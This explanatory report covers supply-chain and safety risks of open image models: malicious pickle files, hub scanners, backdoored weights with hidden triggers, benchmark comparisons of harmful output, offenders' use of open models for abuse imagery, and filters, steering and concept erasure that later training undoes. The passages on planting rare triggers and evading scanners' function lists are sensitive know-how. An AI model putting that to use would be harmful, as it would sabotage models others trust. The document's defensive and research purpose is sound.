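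Safetensors, a newer format, contains no instructions. The file begins with the length of its header, then the header, which lists the name, number type, shape and position of each table of weights. The rest of the file is numbers. A LoRA table of 1,000 by 8 values, stored at 16 bits each, takes up 16,000 bytes, so the header might give its position as bytes 0 to 16,000. The program copies the numbers into memory, and the format has no way to specify a function call.

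The safetensors format protects users from code hidden in a model file, but not from any code in the plug-ins, workflows or installation scripts that a model's page may also offer. An attacker could also exploit a programming error in the software that reads safetensors files, although the format's simple layout leaves fewer places for such errors than a format that rebuilds arbitrary objects.

People who need an old pickle file can use a restricted loader, which runs only the few functions needed to rebuild weights. PyTorch, the library that most image programs rely on, has used this loader by default since version 2.6, but older installations don't, and programs can still turn the restriction off. Loading the file once on an isolated machine and saving the weights as safetensors is safer for a model that many people will use.

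Hubs also scan uploaded files for this problem. Hugging Face checks for known malware and lists the functions that a pickle file would call, so that users can spot any that have nothing to do with weights. Civitai scans uploads too. These scanners rely partly on lists of suspicious functions, so an attacker can look for a harmful function that isn't listed. Hub scans also don't cover files shared through forums or private links. The Comfy registry's scanner worked, but it took until 21 October to flag files published from 17 October onwards.

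### Sabotaged weights that contain no code

A safetensors file can still hold a model that someone has trained to misbehave. In a backdoored model, a secret trigger, such as an unusual word or symbol in the prompt, makes the model draw something the attacker chose. Without the trigger, it draws normal pictures. The model might put a company's logo on every bottle, for example, or draw an insulting picture whenever a prompt contains a politician's name. Researchers have planted backdoors in image models in laboratory experiments.

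Researchers usually judge an attack by the share of triggered prompts that produce the planted picture, and by how much worse the model's ordinary pictures have become. The attacker wants a high success rate with no visible loss of quality. Users would quickly abandon a model that became worse at everything, and one that drew the planted picture too often would reveal the backdoor.

Ordinary testing is unlikely to find a rare trigger. If a proportion p of normal prompts contain the trigger, the chance that n test prompts include it at least once is 1 − (1 − p)^n. If the trigger occurs in one prompt in 100,000, then 1,000 test pictures have about a 1% chance of revealing it. A tester would need about 300,000 pictures for a 95% chance, which would take 35 days at 10 seconds each. An attacker can also invent a trigger that no honest user would type, so that random testing never finds it.

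A rare trigger also limits the attacker, because people are unlikely to type it by chance. The planted picture may never appear unless the attacker can add the trigger to other people's prompts or publish a prompt containing it for others to copy. A common trigger reaches more people but is easier to discover. The most useful backdoor for advertising or propaganda would therefore use an everyday word and change the picture slightly, perhaps by favouring one brand of shoe. Testers might mistake this for a bias in the training pictures.

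LoRAs offer an easy way to spread sabotaged weights because these add-ons are small and people download many of them. A malicious trigger can also look normal in a LoRA, because creators often train LoRAs to respond strongly to a special word and tell users to include it in their prompts. A user can compare images made with and without the LoRA from the same prompt and starting noise, but this shows only how the LoRA affects the prompts tested.

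Comparing a suspect checkpoint with the developer's original is a stronger test when the two should be identical, because any difference in the weights is then a warning. It helps much less with a model that its maker openly trained further, since that training may have changed nearly all the weights. Merging models can also carry a backdoor into the new model, and the person merging them may not know that one of them had it. The effect is likely to be weaker when the sabotaged model makes up a smaller share of the merge, but no fixed share guarantees that it disappears.

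Sabotaged weights are much less useful to an attacker than hostile code. The program uses weights only to calculate a picture, so they can't read a password or mine cryptocurrency. The attacks on ComfyUI users described above all used code, plug-ins or open servers. A backdoor in the weights is probably a nuisance to someone making pictures at home. It matters more to a business that publishes pictures automatically, because an insulting or misleading picture could reach customers before anyone checks it.

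### What a user can check

No single check covers hostile code, sabotaged weights and open servers.

| Check | What it helps with | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Fake copies and plug-ins from unknown accounts | A known author who is dishonest or whose account someone has taken over |
| Hash | A file that someone changed after its developer published it | Anything harmful in the original |
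| Signature | A false file placed on the developer's page | A dishonest developer or a stolen signing key |
| Format | Code hidden in a pickle checkpoint | Sabotaged weights, plug-ins and scripts |
| Isolation | Theft of passwords and files from the rest of the machine | Misuse of whatever the isolated program can reach |
| Network exposure | Strangers using an open server | Anything hostile that the user installs |

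A hash is a short string calculated from the whole file. Changing one weight gives a completely different hash, so a match with the developer's published hash means the copy is exact. But an intruder who can replace the file on a web page can usually replace the hash beside it. Intruders broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and anyone worried that a model there might have changed can compare it with a hash or copy saved before the break-in. A signature is harder to fake because the developer makes it with a private key that doesn't have to be on the hub, but many makers of image models and LoRAs don't provide one.

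Plug-ins need more caution than model files because they always contain code. Users can install fewer plug-ins, avoid those published in the last few days, and remove those they no longer use. Waiting a week before installing would have avoided the two malicious upscalers in the Comfy registry, but it would have helped less against LLMVISION, which appears to have been online for longer. Waiting to install updates also delays urgent security fixes.

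Isolation limits the damage when these checks fail. The user can run ComfyUI in a container or a virtual machine, which separates it from the rest of the computer, and give it access only to the folders with models and pictures. A malicious plug-in would then be unable to read passwords saved in the browser. It could still use the graphics card to mine cryptocurrency, so it also helps to block outgoing connections that the program doesn't need.

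If an attacker breaks into a program running in a container, the container protects only what is kept outside it. Snyk tested ComfyDeploy, a service that runs ComfyUI for its customers, and used a risky plug-in to get into the container running the program, where Amazon cloud keys were stored. ComfyDeploy cancelled the keys promptly after Snyk reported the problem. Someone who runs ComfyUI on a rented machine can avoid the same mistake by leaving cloud keys off it, or by using a key that gives access to only one storage folder.

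The simplest defence against the campaign Censys found is to keep ComfyUI's default setting, which accepts connections only from the computer it runs on. A user who needs access from another computer can connect through a VPN (an encrypted private connection), as heise's *ComfyUI servers* (2026) recommends, or put a login in front of ComfyUI. Limiting access to the home or office network also keeps out most strangers, but not malware already on another machine on that network.

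Someone who finds that her server was open should look for plug-ins she didn't install and check the workflow that loads at start-up. If there are signs of a break-in, reinstalling the whole system is safer than deleting the miner, because the malware had many ways of coming back. She should also use a different computer to replace every password and key that was stored on the machine, because stolen copies would still work after a reinstall.

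## Are older image models more harmful than newer ones?

Tests disagree about whether older image models are more harmful than newer ones, partly because researchers chose their test prompts in different ways. Developers trained the older models before they knew much about how people would abuse them, and copies still run on home computers without any of the filters that came later. But newer models are better at drawing whatever a user asks for, including forbidden things.

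### Eight open-weight models on the same prompts

*T2I-RiskyPrompt* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a Tianjin University study, is the broadest comparison. It tested eight open-weight models on 6,432 prompts that ask for forbidden pictures. The prompts fall into 14 categories, including explicit sexual content, blood, drug crime, company logos, cartoon characters and political figures.

Each model made two pictures per prompt and was scored by its risk ratio, the share of prompts for which at least one of the two pictures contained the forbidden content. A model that draws such content in half of its attempts would have a risk ratio of about 75%, because both pictures would be harmless only a quarter of the time. A small AI model that can read pictures judged them using a description of the forbidden details for each prompt, and it was correct in 91.8% of cases on average.

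| Model | Released | Average risk ratio over 14 categories | Risk ratio for explicit sexual content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 2022 | 79.0% | 97.6% |
| PixArt | 2023 | 77.4% | 20.8% |
| SDXL | 2023 | 82.0% | 70.7% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 2024 | 92.3% | 83.4% |
| FLUX | 2024 | 88.9% | 95.5% |
| Janus-Pro | 2025 | 88.8% | 97.4% |
| CogView4 | 2025 | 88.1% | 76.0% |
| HiDream | 2025 | 90.3% | 78.1% |

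The newer models are more harmful on average. Zhang and colleagues conclude that models with stronger drawing ability carry greater risk, and the categories in which Stable Diffusion 1.4 lags fit this explanation. It succeeded on 72.7% of the theft prompts, against 90.9% for Stable Diffusion 3, and on 73.7% of the logo prompts, against 98.2%. A theft scene needs people and objects arranged correctly, and a logo often needs legible lettering.

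The average weights every category equally, so logos count as much as explicit sexual pictures. Several illegal-activity categories contain fewer than 300 prompts, while the largest categories contain over 800. Leaving out the four illegal-activity categories cuts the gap between Stable Diffusion 1.4 and Stable Diffusion 3 from 13 points to 8.

The order changes for explicit sexual content, which matters most to people who fear becoming the subject of NCII. Stable Diffusion 1.4, the oldest model, scored highest, and PixArt scored lowest by a wide margin. PixArt's images often failed to match the explicit prompts, so Zhang and colleagues infer that its developers deliberately suppressed such content. They saw similar signs in SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3. But FLUX and Janus-Pro, released two and three years after Stable Diffusion 1.4, scored almost as high. The developer's choices seem to matter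 more here than the release date.

### How the choice of prompts favoured two models

Zhang and colleagues started with 12,251 prompts. They had GPT-4o rewrite most of them in clear English and removed near-duplicates. They then used Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX to make four pictures for each prompt, and threw out any prompt whose pictures lacked the forbidden content. Both models were also among the eight that the team later compared.

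Choosing test prompts because they worked on one model can make that model look more harmful than another. Suppose a researcher tests models A and B on 1,000 prompts, and each produces forbidden content for 600 of them, a risk ratio of 60%. The two models have 400 of those prompts in common. If the researcher then keeps only the 600 prompts that worked on A, A's risk ratio rises to 100% and B's to 67%.

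The screening called for four pictures per prompt, and the surviving prompts came with 20,792 forbidden pictures, about 81% of that total. High scores for Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX were therefore almost certain before the comparison began. The three models from 2025 were not used in the screening and still scored 9 to 11 points higher than Stable Diffusion 1.4. This is probably not independent support for the claim that newer models are riskier, because these models probably interpret long, clear sentences in much the same way as Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX, so prompts that suit one are likely to suit the others.

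In a better check, reported in their supplement, Zhang and colleagues also ran the models on five older prompt sets for the four kinds of content that all the sets include (sexual, violent, disturbing and illegal). Each model made one picture per prompt, and the same two automatic detectors judged the pictures from every set. The table gives the share of pictures flagged, and its combined row weights each older set by its number of prompts.

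| Prompt set | Prompts | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | SDXL | Stable Diffusion 3 | FLUX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnsafeDiffusion | 434 | 44.7% | 41.2% | 42.2% | 34.6% |
| I2P | 3,270 | 33.6% | 28.6% | 32.1% | 23.1% |
| T2VSafetyBench | 1,961 | 52.0% | 39.6% | 51.2% | 46.8% |
| SafeSora | 2,785 | 58.9% | 52.5% | 56.4% | 45.4% |
| T2ISafety | 424 | 53.8% | 33.6% | 48.8% | 44.7% |
| The five older sets combined | 8,874 | 47.1% | 39.4% | 45.2% | 36.9% |
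| T2I-RiskyPrompt | 3,484 | 69.0% | 60.8% | 78.5% | 75.8% |

Stable Diffusion 1.4 scored higher than the other three models on every older prompt set. Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX overtook it only on the set the researchers had screened with those two models. The detectors and the number of pictures are the same in every row, so the reversal must come from the prompts.

The older sets, UnsafeDiffusion and I2P, probably favour high scores for early versions of Stable Diffusion because they took their prompts from Lexica, a site that displays pictures made with Stable Diffusion beside their prompts. T2VSafetyBench and SafeSora, which researchers built to test video generators, have no obvious link to Stable Diffusion. On those two sets, Stable Diffusion 1.4 scored only 0.8 and 2.5 points higher than Stable Diffusion 3, though its lead over FLUX was larger.

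Zhang and colleagues object that the older prompts are badly written. They measured this with perplexity, which rises as a text becomes less predictable to a language model. Their own set, T2I-RiskyPrompt, scored 86, and the older sets scored between 1,891 and 3,143. A muddled prompt can produce a forbidden picture by accident, so the older sets partly measure how often this happens, while T2I-RiskyPrompt measures how well a model follows a clear request. An ordinary user may be more likely to get an unwanted sexual picture from the older model, while someone who writes careful prompts to get forbidden pictures may succeed more often with the newer one.

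A fairer test would choose all its prompts before running any model, or drop only the prompts that fail on every model. Dropping those can't change the models' ranking, because it removes the same number of failures from each total. The test would include short and muddled prompts as well as polished ones, and report the results for each kind separately. People would also check a sample of each model's pictures, because automatic judges may make more mistakes on one model's pictures than on another's.

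### Newer designs that understand more

Many newer image generators, such as Janus-Pro, are multimodal language models, which handle text and pictures in one system. In *When Understanding Becomes a Risk*, Leng, Chu and colleagues (2026) compared five open models of this kind with two diffusion models, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and its faster Turbo version. They switched off all external filters and had each model make ten pictures for each of 1,184 prompts. An OpenAI moderation tool then labelled the 82,880 pictures, and it agreed with human reviewers 89.2% of the time in a check on 400 of them.

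The multimodal models produced more unsafe pictures than the diffusion models. On a set of 30 long, detailed prompts, the tool flagged 28.0% of the pictures from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and 20.0% of those from Turbo, compared with 30.0% (TokenFlow) to 61.3% (Janus-Pro) for the multimodal models. All seven models date from 2024 or 2025, so the study compares designs rather than older and newer models. Still, a user who replaces an old diffusion model with a recent multimodal one may be moving to a system that produces more unsafe pictures.

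Leng and colleagues think part of the difference comes from diffusion models failing to understand the prompt. They picked 50 unsafe prompts with complicated wording and wrote a harmless version of each. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large returned damaged pictures, such as black patches or illegible text, for 80.0% of the unsafe requests and 75.5% of the harmless ones. The rates are so similar that a built-in reaction to unsafe words can't be the main cause. None of the multimodal models returned damaged pictures more than 5.5% of the time. The moderation tool labelled 99.4% of the damaged pictures from unsafe prompts as safe, so it counted failures to draw anything recognisable as safe results.

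Damage can account for some of the gaps but not all. The researchers repeated the test with a filter that blocks sexual pictures. On 500 prompts taken from the message board 4chan, 2.7% of the pictures from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large were still unsafe, compared with 14.4% from the multimodal model Bagel. If four fifths of the Stable Diffusion pictures were damaged throughout, the rate among the intact ones would be about 13.5%, close to Bagel's. This is a rough estimate, because the team had picked the 50 prompts for their difficulty. It also doesn't explain the higher rate for the multimodal model VILA-U, which was 36.9% on the same prompts.

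The same thing happened in Chinese. When the team translated the 30 long prompts, both diffusion models scored zero because they returned damaged or unrelated pictures, while VILA-U scored 24.3%. The diffusion models' failure prevents harm only when users write in Chinese, and those users can switch to English.

DALL-E 2, which dates from 2022 like Stable Diffusion 1.4, did far better than either group. In an additional test, a different automatic judge rated 4.3% of its pictures from 30 short template prompts unsafe, compared with 49.0% for a version of FLUX. On the long versions of those prompts, the figures were 1.0% and 35.0%. Leng and colleagues attribute the low scores largely to OpenAI's service, which rejected many of the requests before the model drew anything. They still count DALL-E 2 as further evidence that diffusion models are safer than multimodal ones, but this evidence is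 weak because the test measured the service and its filters together with the model. DALL-E 2 shows that a hosted model can be old and still hard to misuse. OpenAI has since shut it down, so outsiders can't test it again.

### What changes as a model ages

People who call old models dangerous may have in mind their ability, their training data, their filters or the software around them.

Newer models generally draw better, which is evidence against older models being more harmful. But users can improve an old base model with LoRAs, and tests of the base model alone don't measure this. Total harm also depends on how often people use a model. The average risk ratio of Stable Diffusion 3 is 1.17 times that of Stable Diffusion 1.4, so the older model would produce forbidden content the same number of times if it received 17% more of the same requests. Popularity can easily differ by more than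 that. Stable Diffusion 1.5 still had millions of monthly downloads three years after its release.

The best evidence that older models are more harmful comes from their training data. Early developers collected pictures from the web with little screening, and researchers later found links to child sexual abuse images in the dataset used to train Stable Diffusion 1.5. SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3 have lower scores for explicit content, which suggests that some later developers learned from this. Leng and colleagues also cite Wu and colleagues (2024), who found that successive versions of Stable Diffusion produced fewer unsafe pictures but showed stronger social biases. However, other developers showed little such restraint when they released newer models such as FLUX and Janus-Pro.

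Whether a model has filters depends more on who runs it than on its age, since a provider can add them to a model of any age and a home user can leave them out. When Zhang and colleagues put four filters around Stable Diffusion 1.4, its average risk ratio fell from 79.0% to 8.9%, a much bigger difference than between any two of the eight models. This drop overstates the filters' effect because the team built one of them from words in the test prompts.

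Unpatched software, such as an old version of ComfyUI-Manager, mainly endangers the person who runs the model. A new model in an outdated program is just as exposed. A user who wants to keep an old model can update the program and convert any pickle file to safetensors, so this risk alone does not make it necessary to replace the model.

### What offenders use

The best evidence on actual abuse concerns child sexual abuse material (CSAM). The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British organisation that finds CSAM online and works to remove it, assessed 8,029 AI-generated images and videos as realistic child sexual abuse in 2025 (*Harm without limits*, 2026), 14% more than the year before (*‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high*, 2026). In October 2026 the IWF (2026) announced that it had found more AI-generated images in the first half of the year than in all of 2025. Free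 Press Journal's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026) gives the totals as 6,310 for the half-year and just over 4,500 for 2025.

Video accounts for much of the change in 2025. The IWF counted 3,443 AI-generated videos that year, up from 13 the year before. If the totals are comparable, still images fell from about 7,000 in 2024 to about 4,600 in 2025, before this year's rise. The jump in videos is strong evidence that new tools cause new harm, since the image models of 2022 couldn't make realistic video. All these numbers include only what analysts found. The IWF warns that offenders also keep material on offline devices and share it over encrypted networks, where the IWF can't see it.

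Offenders prefer open systems, which the IWF calls their "tool of choice" because these systems run on the user's own machine, accept any prompt and have no meaningful moderation. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) likewise identifies modified open-weight image models as the most common tools for making AI-generated CSAM. On some dark-web forums, offenders advise one another against cloud-based models such as xAI's Grok Imagine because they fear the company could trace them. Some forums ban users who try such services.

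The IWF distinguishes image models by whether they are open or cloud-based, not by age. Every reason it gives for offenders preferring open models applies as much to one from 2022 as to one released this month. Offenders also have a reason to move on from old models. The IWF expects them to benefit from advances that appear first in commercial hosted systems, citing estimates that open models are several months behind those systems and that the gap is narrowing.

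Many offenders also use altered models. IWF analysts who examined one dark-web forum in December 2025 found 202 separate models, including some trained to imitate known victims. Benchmarks that test models as released don't measure the effect of such changes. A newer model whose developer removed sexual content may be safer at release, but the advantage shrinks once somebody trains the content back in and shares the result. At least for this kind of abuse, the time this takes for each generation of models would be a more useful measure of safety than the score at release.

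### Do detectors and watermarks cover old models?

Detectors of AI-generated pictures tend to work best on pictures from the models they were trained on, so pictures from older models have so far been easier to detect. Leng and colleagues report that Wu and colleagues found detectors trained on earlier versions of Stable Diffusion did worse on later ones. Leng and colleagues saw a similar gap between model designs. One open detector recognised more than 81% of the pictures from both Stable Diffusion 3.5 models but only 47.8% of those from Janus, a multimodal model. More detailed prompts made pictures from the multimodal models harder to detect, even for the team's best detector. Its accuracy on TokenFlow fell from 93.4% to 79.9%, while its accuracy on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo stayed near 99.7%.

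Retraining a detector closes most of the gap, but the detector can then miss pictures from models left out of its training data. Leng and colleagues trained a detector from scratch on pictures from all seven models, and it recognised over 90% of each model's output. When they trained it only on pictures from Janus, it was nearly perfect on Janus and poor on the others, including the diffusion models. They tested no generator from 2022, but their result suggests that a detector retrained only on the latest pictures could miss older ones. Preventing this may take few pictures, since in one experiment the team improved an existing detector with just 200 generated pictures from each model. Once a provider shuts down a hosted model, nobody outside can make more pictures with it, so detector makers need to save samples beforehand.

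Watermarks leave a larger gap. A provider can mark only the pictures it makes after it adopts the watermark, so earlier ones stay unmarked. Pictures made at home may also lack a watermark, because the user has an older copy of the program or has turned watermarking off. Bengio and colleagues also warn that fairly simple processing can remove, forge or degrade a watermark. A missing watermark is therefore almost no help in telling whether a picture came from an old model, a home computer or a camera.

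## Can a flaw in an image model be patched?

The provider of a hosted model can often block a certain kind of picture within hours by changing the checks around the model. Changing the weights so that the model can no longer make such pictures is harder. It can make harmless pictures worse, and ordinary further training may bring the ability back. People who run a model themselves get a fix only if they choose to install it.

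The table starts with the checks outside the model and works inwards to the weights. The times are rough estimates.

| Fix | How fast | Whom it reaches | What it may break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the filter | Minutes for a word list or a threshold, weeks if a classifier needs new training | Everyone who uses the hosted service | Harmless requests that resemble forbidden ones |
| Change the instructions for rewriting prompts | Minutes to hours, plus testing | Everyone whose prompts the service rewrites | The match between the request and the picture |
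| Steer generation | Days, or longer if the method needs training | Users of the hosted service, and home users who install it | Details of harmless pictures |
| Edit the weights | Hours of training, then days or weeks of retesting | Customers who move to the new snapshot and people who download the new checkpoint | Counting, colours and subjects related to the erased one |
| Retrain on cleaned data | Months | The same people as a weight edit | Anything the model learned only from the removed pictures |
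| Switch the feature off | Minutes | Everyone who uses the hosted service | Every harmless use of the feature |

### Filters and rewritten prompts

A filter may do nothing about a harm its makers didn't have in mind. Zhang and colleagues tested four filters individually on Stable Diffusion 1.4, as well as the combination that cut its average risk ratio from 79.0% to 8.9%. A picture classifier for sexual content lowered the risk ratio for explicit pictures from 97.6% to 17.2%, but the ratio for company logos stayed at 73.7%. The average risk ratio over all 14 categories was 66.2% with this filter, 51.0% with a second picture classifier (Q16), 17.0% with a prompt classifier and 11.9% with a word list taken from the test prompts.

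The comparison covers only forbidden requests, so it doesn't show how many harmless prompts each filter would have refused. A provider that blocks a few more words after a scandal may learn only from customer complaints that it is also refusing harmless prompts. People also regularly find ways round filters, so a provider has to keep updating them.

Some services have a language model rewrite each prompt before the image model receives it, as Microsoft's Azure did with DALL-E. The provider can change the rewriter's instructions almost as quickly as it can edit a word list, for example by telling it to describe every person as fully clothed. The user gets a usable picture where a filter would have blocked the request. But the rewriter also alters legitimate requests, such as one for an anatomical drawing, and the user may not know why the result is wrong.

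### Steering the picture as it forms

Steering leaves the prompt and the weights alone and changes the calculation at each denoising step. The program normally predicts the noise twice, once with the prompt (ε_p) and once with an empty prompt (ε_0), and exaggerates the difference between the two:

ε = ε_0 + s(ε_p − ε_0)

The number s is often about 7.5. A negative prompt describes what the picture should not contain. When there is one, the program replaces ε_0 with ε_n, the prediction for the unwanted content, so each step moves the picture away from that content. This needs no training, so a provider can try it the same day. Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD) is a more elaborate method that adjusts this guidance when it leads towards unsafe content.

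*PromptGuard* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) trains the steering signal instead of writing it. It adds vectors to the end of every prompt that work like extra words but correspond to no word in any language. The team made safe versions of unsafe pictures, changing only the offending parts, then adjusted the vectors to move the model's noise predictions towards the safe versions and away from the originals. They also trained on harmless prompts and their pictures so that the vectors would leave ordinary requests alone.

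The PromptGuard team trained separate vectors for sexual, violent, political and disturbing content and joined them together. The team later added a set for self-harm, so a provider could respond to a new problem without repeating the earlier work. On average, 5.84% of the pictures were still unsafe according to one automatic judge and 6.18% according to another. PromptGuard did better than eight other defences and ran 3.8 times as fast as earlier moderation methods. But home users can leave the vectors out, as they can with InGuard's checks.

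### One weight edit, step by step

Concept erasure changes the model's weights, so there is no separate check to switch off. Some methods edit the denoising network and others only the text encoder. *The Illusion of High Utility in Safety Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Yousaf, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) describes SAGE, a method that edits only the text encoder and was tested on Stable Diffusion 1.4.

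1. The developer makes a copy of the text encoder. The original, T_0, stays fixed as a reference, and training changes only the copy, T. The denoising network also stays as it was.
2. The developer collects pairs of prompts, each with a sexual prompt and a safe counterpart. Yousaf and colleagues used 6,911 pairs.
3. Training pushes the copy's vectors for each sexual prompt towards a safe target. The safety loss, L_safe, falls as they get closer.
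4. For harmless prompts, training keeps the copy's vectors close to the original's. The loss for this is L_util = 1 − the average of cos(T(p), T_0(p)), where p is a harmless prompt and the cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way.
5. The program adjusts the copy's weights slightly to reduce the combined loss, then repeats this with the next 128 pairs.

The team trained on the pairs twice, making only about 108 adjustments, so training is quick. A developer would spend most of their time checking what else has changed.

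Many earlier methods use only these two losses. Yousaf and colleagues argue that this protects each harmless prompt separately but not the relations between prompts. In the original encoder, "three golden retrievers" lies close to "three dogs" and far from "cat". An edit can squeeze all the vectors closer together and change which ones are neighbours, making the model more likely to confuse numbers, colours and kinds of object.

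SAGE therefore adds two losses:

L = L_safe + λ_u·L_util + λ_s·L_spread + λ_l·L_local

The λ values set how much each part counts. L_spread is max(0, S_0 − S), where S_0 and S are the spread of the prompt vectors in the original and edited encoders, measured as their average squared distance from their mean. If S_0 is 0.50 and S has fallen to 0.40, for example, L_spread is 0.10. There is no penalty if the spread grows.

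L_local protects each prompt's 15 nearest neighbours. It is 1 minus the correlation between the neighbours' similarities before and after the edit. Preserving all these similarities could also preserve links between harmless words and nudity, so the program adds the vector for "nudity" to the edited vectors before measuring their similarities.

### The cost to harmless pictures

Developers usually check an edited model with FID, which measures how far its pictures are from a reference set, and CLIPScore, which rates how well each picture fits its prompt overall. Neither test checks details such as whether a vase has the requested colour or whether there are three vases instead of two. TIFA checks these details by having a separate model answer over 25,000 questions about pictures generated from about 4,000 prompts.

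The table gives Yousaf and colleagues' results. The second column is the average share of unsafe prompts that produced nudity, across four sets of adversarial prompts and one set of plain sexual prompts. Higher scores are better on both TIFA and GenEval. Janus-4o was also tested on GenEval.

| Method | Unsafe prompts that produced nudity | TIFA | GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (Stable Diffusion 1.4) | 67.6% | 76.3 | 60.8 |
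| SLD | 59.8% | 73.9 | 58.4 |
| SafeCLIP | 38.1% | 60.1 | 39.1 |
| RECE | 18.1% | 74.8 | 56.2 |
| MACE | 7.4% | 62.6 | 36.2 |
| STEREO | 2.5% | 69.9 | 46.7 |
| SAGE | 1.2% | 75.4 | 59.8 |
| DES | 1.0% | 71.6 | 56.7 |
| AdvUnlearn | 0.4% | 63.1 | 54.2 |

The usual tests can miss damage done by an edit, as they did with DES, the method that SAGE builds on. DES had a better FID than the unedited model (16.23 against 17.23, where lower is better), and its CLIPScore fell only from 26.5 to 25.5. But its TIFA score fell by 6.2%, and on prompts about food it fell from 84.1 to 71.1. A restaurant using the model would notice that drop, even though the edit was not meant to change how the model draws food.

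Other methods damaged the model more. After MACE was applied, the model drew two requested objects correctly in 8.8% of GenEval's tests, down from 34.9%. SafeCLIP had the lowest TIFA score in the table and still let through 38.1% of the unsafe prompts, so a large loss of quality doesn't guarantee a safe model.

Yousaf and colleagues' explanation is persuasive because they also tested it by modifying DES. Adding only the spread loss raised the TIFA score from 71.6 to 74.5. Adding only the neighbour loss raised it to 76.0, almost the original score, but the share of unsafe prompts that worked rose from 1.0% to 1.7%. With both losses, the figures were 75.4 and 1.2%. However, this edit covers only sexual content, and providers usually have to block other kinds of images too.

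### Nine defences and several harms

In a more demanding test, Zhang and colleagues applied nine defences to Stable Diffusion 1.4 and had each suppress sexual, violent, disturbing and illegal content together. They tested copyright and politics separately, in one experiment each. The unprotected model's scores in those two experiments match its earlier scores for cartoon characters and political figures, so the tests probably left out logos and political metaphors.

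The table shows the risk ratios. The first three methods steer generation, the next three edit the weights by direct calculation, and the last three train the weights further. A dash means training failed and left the model unusable. The FID values come from the experiment with four harms.

| Method | Sexual | Violent | Disturbing | Illegal | Copyright | Political | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
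| None | 97.6% | 74.2% | 85.2% | 73.7% | 82.6% | 91.4% | |
| Negative prompt | 85.9% | 24.5% | 48.6% | 39.4% | 56.7% | 66.2% | 15.82 |
| SLD | 87.4% | 17.9% | 39.1% | 32.2% | 64.6% | 64.4% | 14.90 |
| Safree | 87.9% | 23.2% | 47.0% | 34.1% | 54.5% | 67.1% | 17.58 |
| UCE | 61.8% | 37.5% | 73.0% | 43.9% | 54.5% | 23.9% | 16.60 |
| RECE | 39.9% | 20.0% | 51.3% | 29.4% | – | – | 23.05 |
| SPEED | 67.0% | 36.4% | 79.9% | 51.1% | 85.4% | 20.1% | 21.81 |
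| SafetyDPO | 46.0% | 18.1% | 30.4% | 31.7% | – | – | 15.82 |
| MACE | 19.0% | 1.1% | 9.6% | 15.3% | 28.1% | 0.5% | 36.52 |
| TRCE | 3.2% | 11.4% | 29.9% | 40.1% | 15.7% | 5.9% | 12.11 |

None of the nine methods satisfactorily patches all the harms. TRCE nearly eliminated explicit sexual pictures and had the best FID, but it still drew illegal activities for 40.1% of the prompts. MACE gave the best overall protection, producing harmful pictures for an average of about 11% of prompts across the four harms, but it had the worst picture quality. Its FID was more than twice that of most other methods, and its CLIPScore fell from 30.97 to 25.08. Yousaf and colleagues also found heavy damage from MACE on different tests, so the result is unlikely to be specific to one benchmark.

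Steering reduced violent content by two thirds or more but barely reduced explicit sexual content, which stayed above 85% with all three methods. A provider that tested a negative prompt only on violence would wrongly conclude that the patch worked well.

Copyright was the hardest category. SPEED scored slightly worse there than the unprotected model, and UCE reduced the risk ratio to 54.5% but worsened the FID to 50.17. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the variety of cartoon characters, which have little in common and can each appear in many forms. Erasing a few hundred of them affects much more of the model than erasing one.

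Some researchers have concluded that different harms need different methods. A developer could apply a separate edit for each harm, but every later edit changes weights that an earlier edit depends on.

### Erased subjects that come back

In *Unstable Unlearning*, Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024) tested what happens to an erased subject when someone trains the model further without trying to restore that subject. They applied seven erasure methods to Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.1, then trained the edited models on randomly chosen pictures that excluded the erased subjects.

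In one task the team erased 100 celebrities from the model and then trained it on pictures of other celebrities. In another it erased cars, ships and birds. A third task covered self-harm, hate, violence and harassment. The table shows how often Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced the erased content before and after the further training, as measured by automatic classifiers.

| Erasure method | Celebrities | Objects | Unsafe content |
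|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14.4% → 95.0% | 19.2% → 99.0% | 54.7% → 84.0% |
| SDD | 55.6% → 96.5% | 0.0% → 35.5% | no usable model |
| EraseDiff | 0.0% → 69.3% | 0.2% → 99.5% | 31.7% → 87.6% |
| SHS | 7.5% → 89.3% | 39.9% → 99.9% | 40.3% → 84.8% |
| SalUn | 36.3% → 93.9% | 83.1% → 91.3% | 84.0% → 87.2% |
| MACE | 4.2% → 39.1% | 4.5% → 3.3% | 27.5% → 31.9% |
| UCE | 0.1% → 0.4% | 2.3% → 3.0% | 64.9% → 67.0% |

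With EraseDiff, the model at first produced no recognisable pictures of the erased celebrities, but then produced them for 69.3% of the prompts. Iron Man, a single fictional character, reappeared less often, in at most 36.7% of the pictures and in none with UCE.

UCE and MACE resisted further training much better than the others, but that alone does not make either a safe choice. UCE had removed little of the unsafe content to begin with, and Zhang and colleagues found similar weakness when they used it against several harms at once. MACE's resistance comes with the loss of quality described above. SalUn's small changes on objects and unsafe content are also weak evidence of resistance, because its erasure had mostly failed before the further training began.

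Suriyakumar and colleagues explain the effect with a simplified mathematical model. In it, erasure removes what the image model learned along a direction u in the space of its weights. A later training step g restores part of this unless g·u = 0, meaning that the step has no component along u. Learning one celebrity's face uses many of the same features as drawing another's, so the overlap is probably large.

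The evidence suggests that even training on something quite different, such as cows, is not harmless. *Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026), which proposes a defence against this problem, cites experiments by George and colleagues in which training on arbitrary subjects revived erased content with every method they examined.

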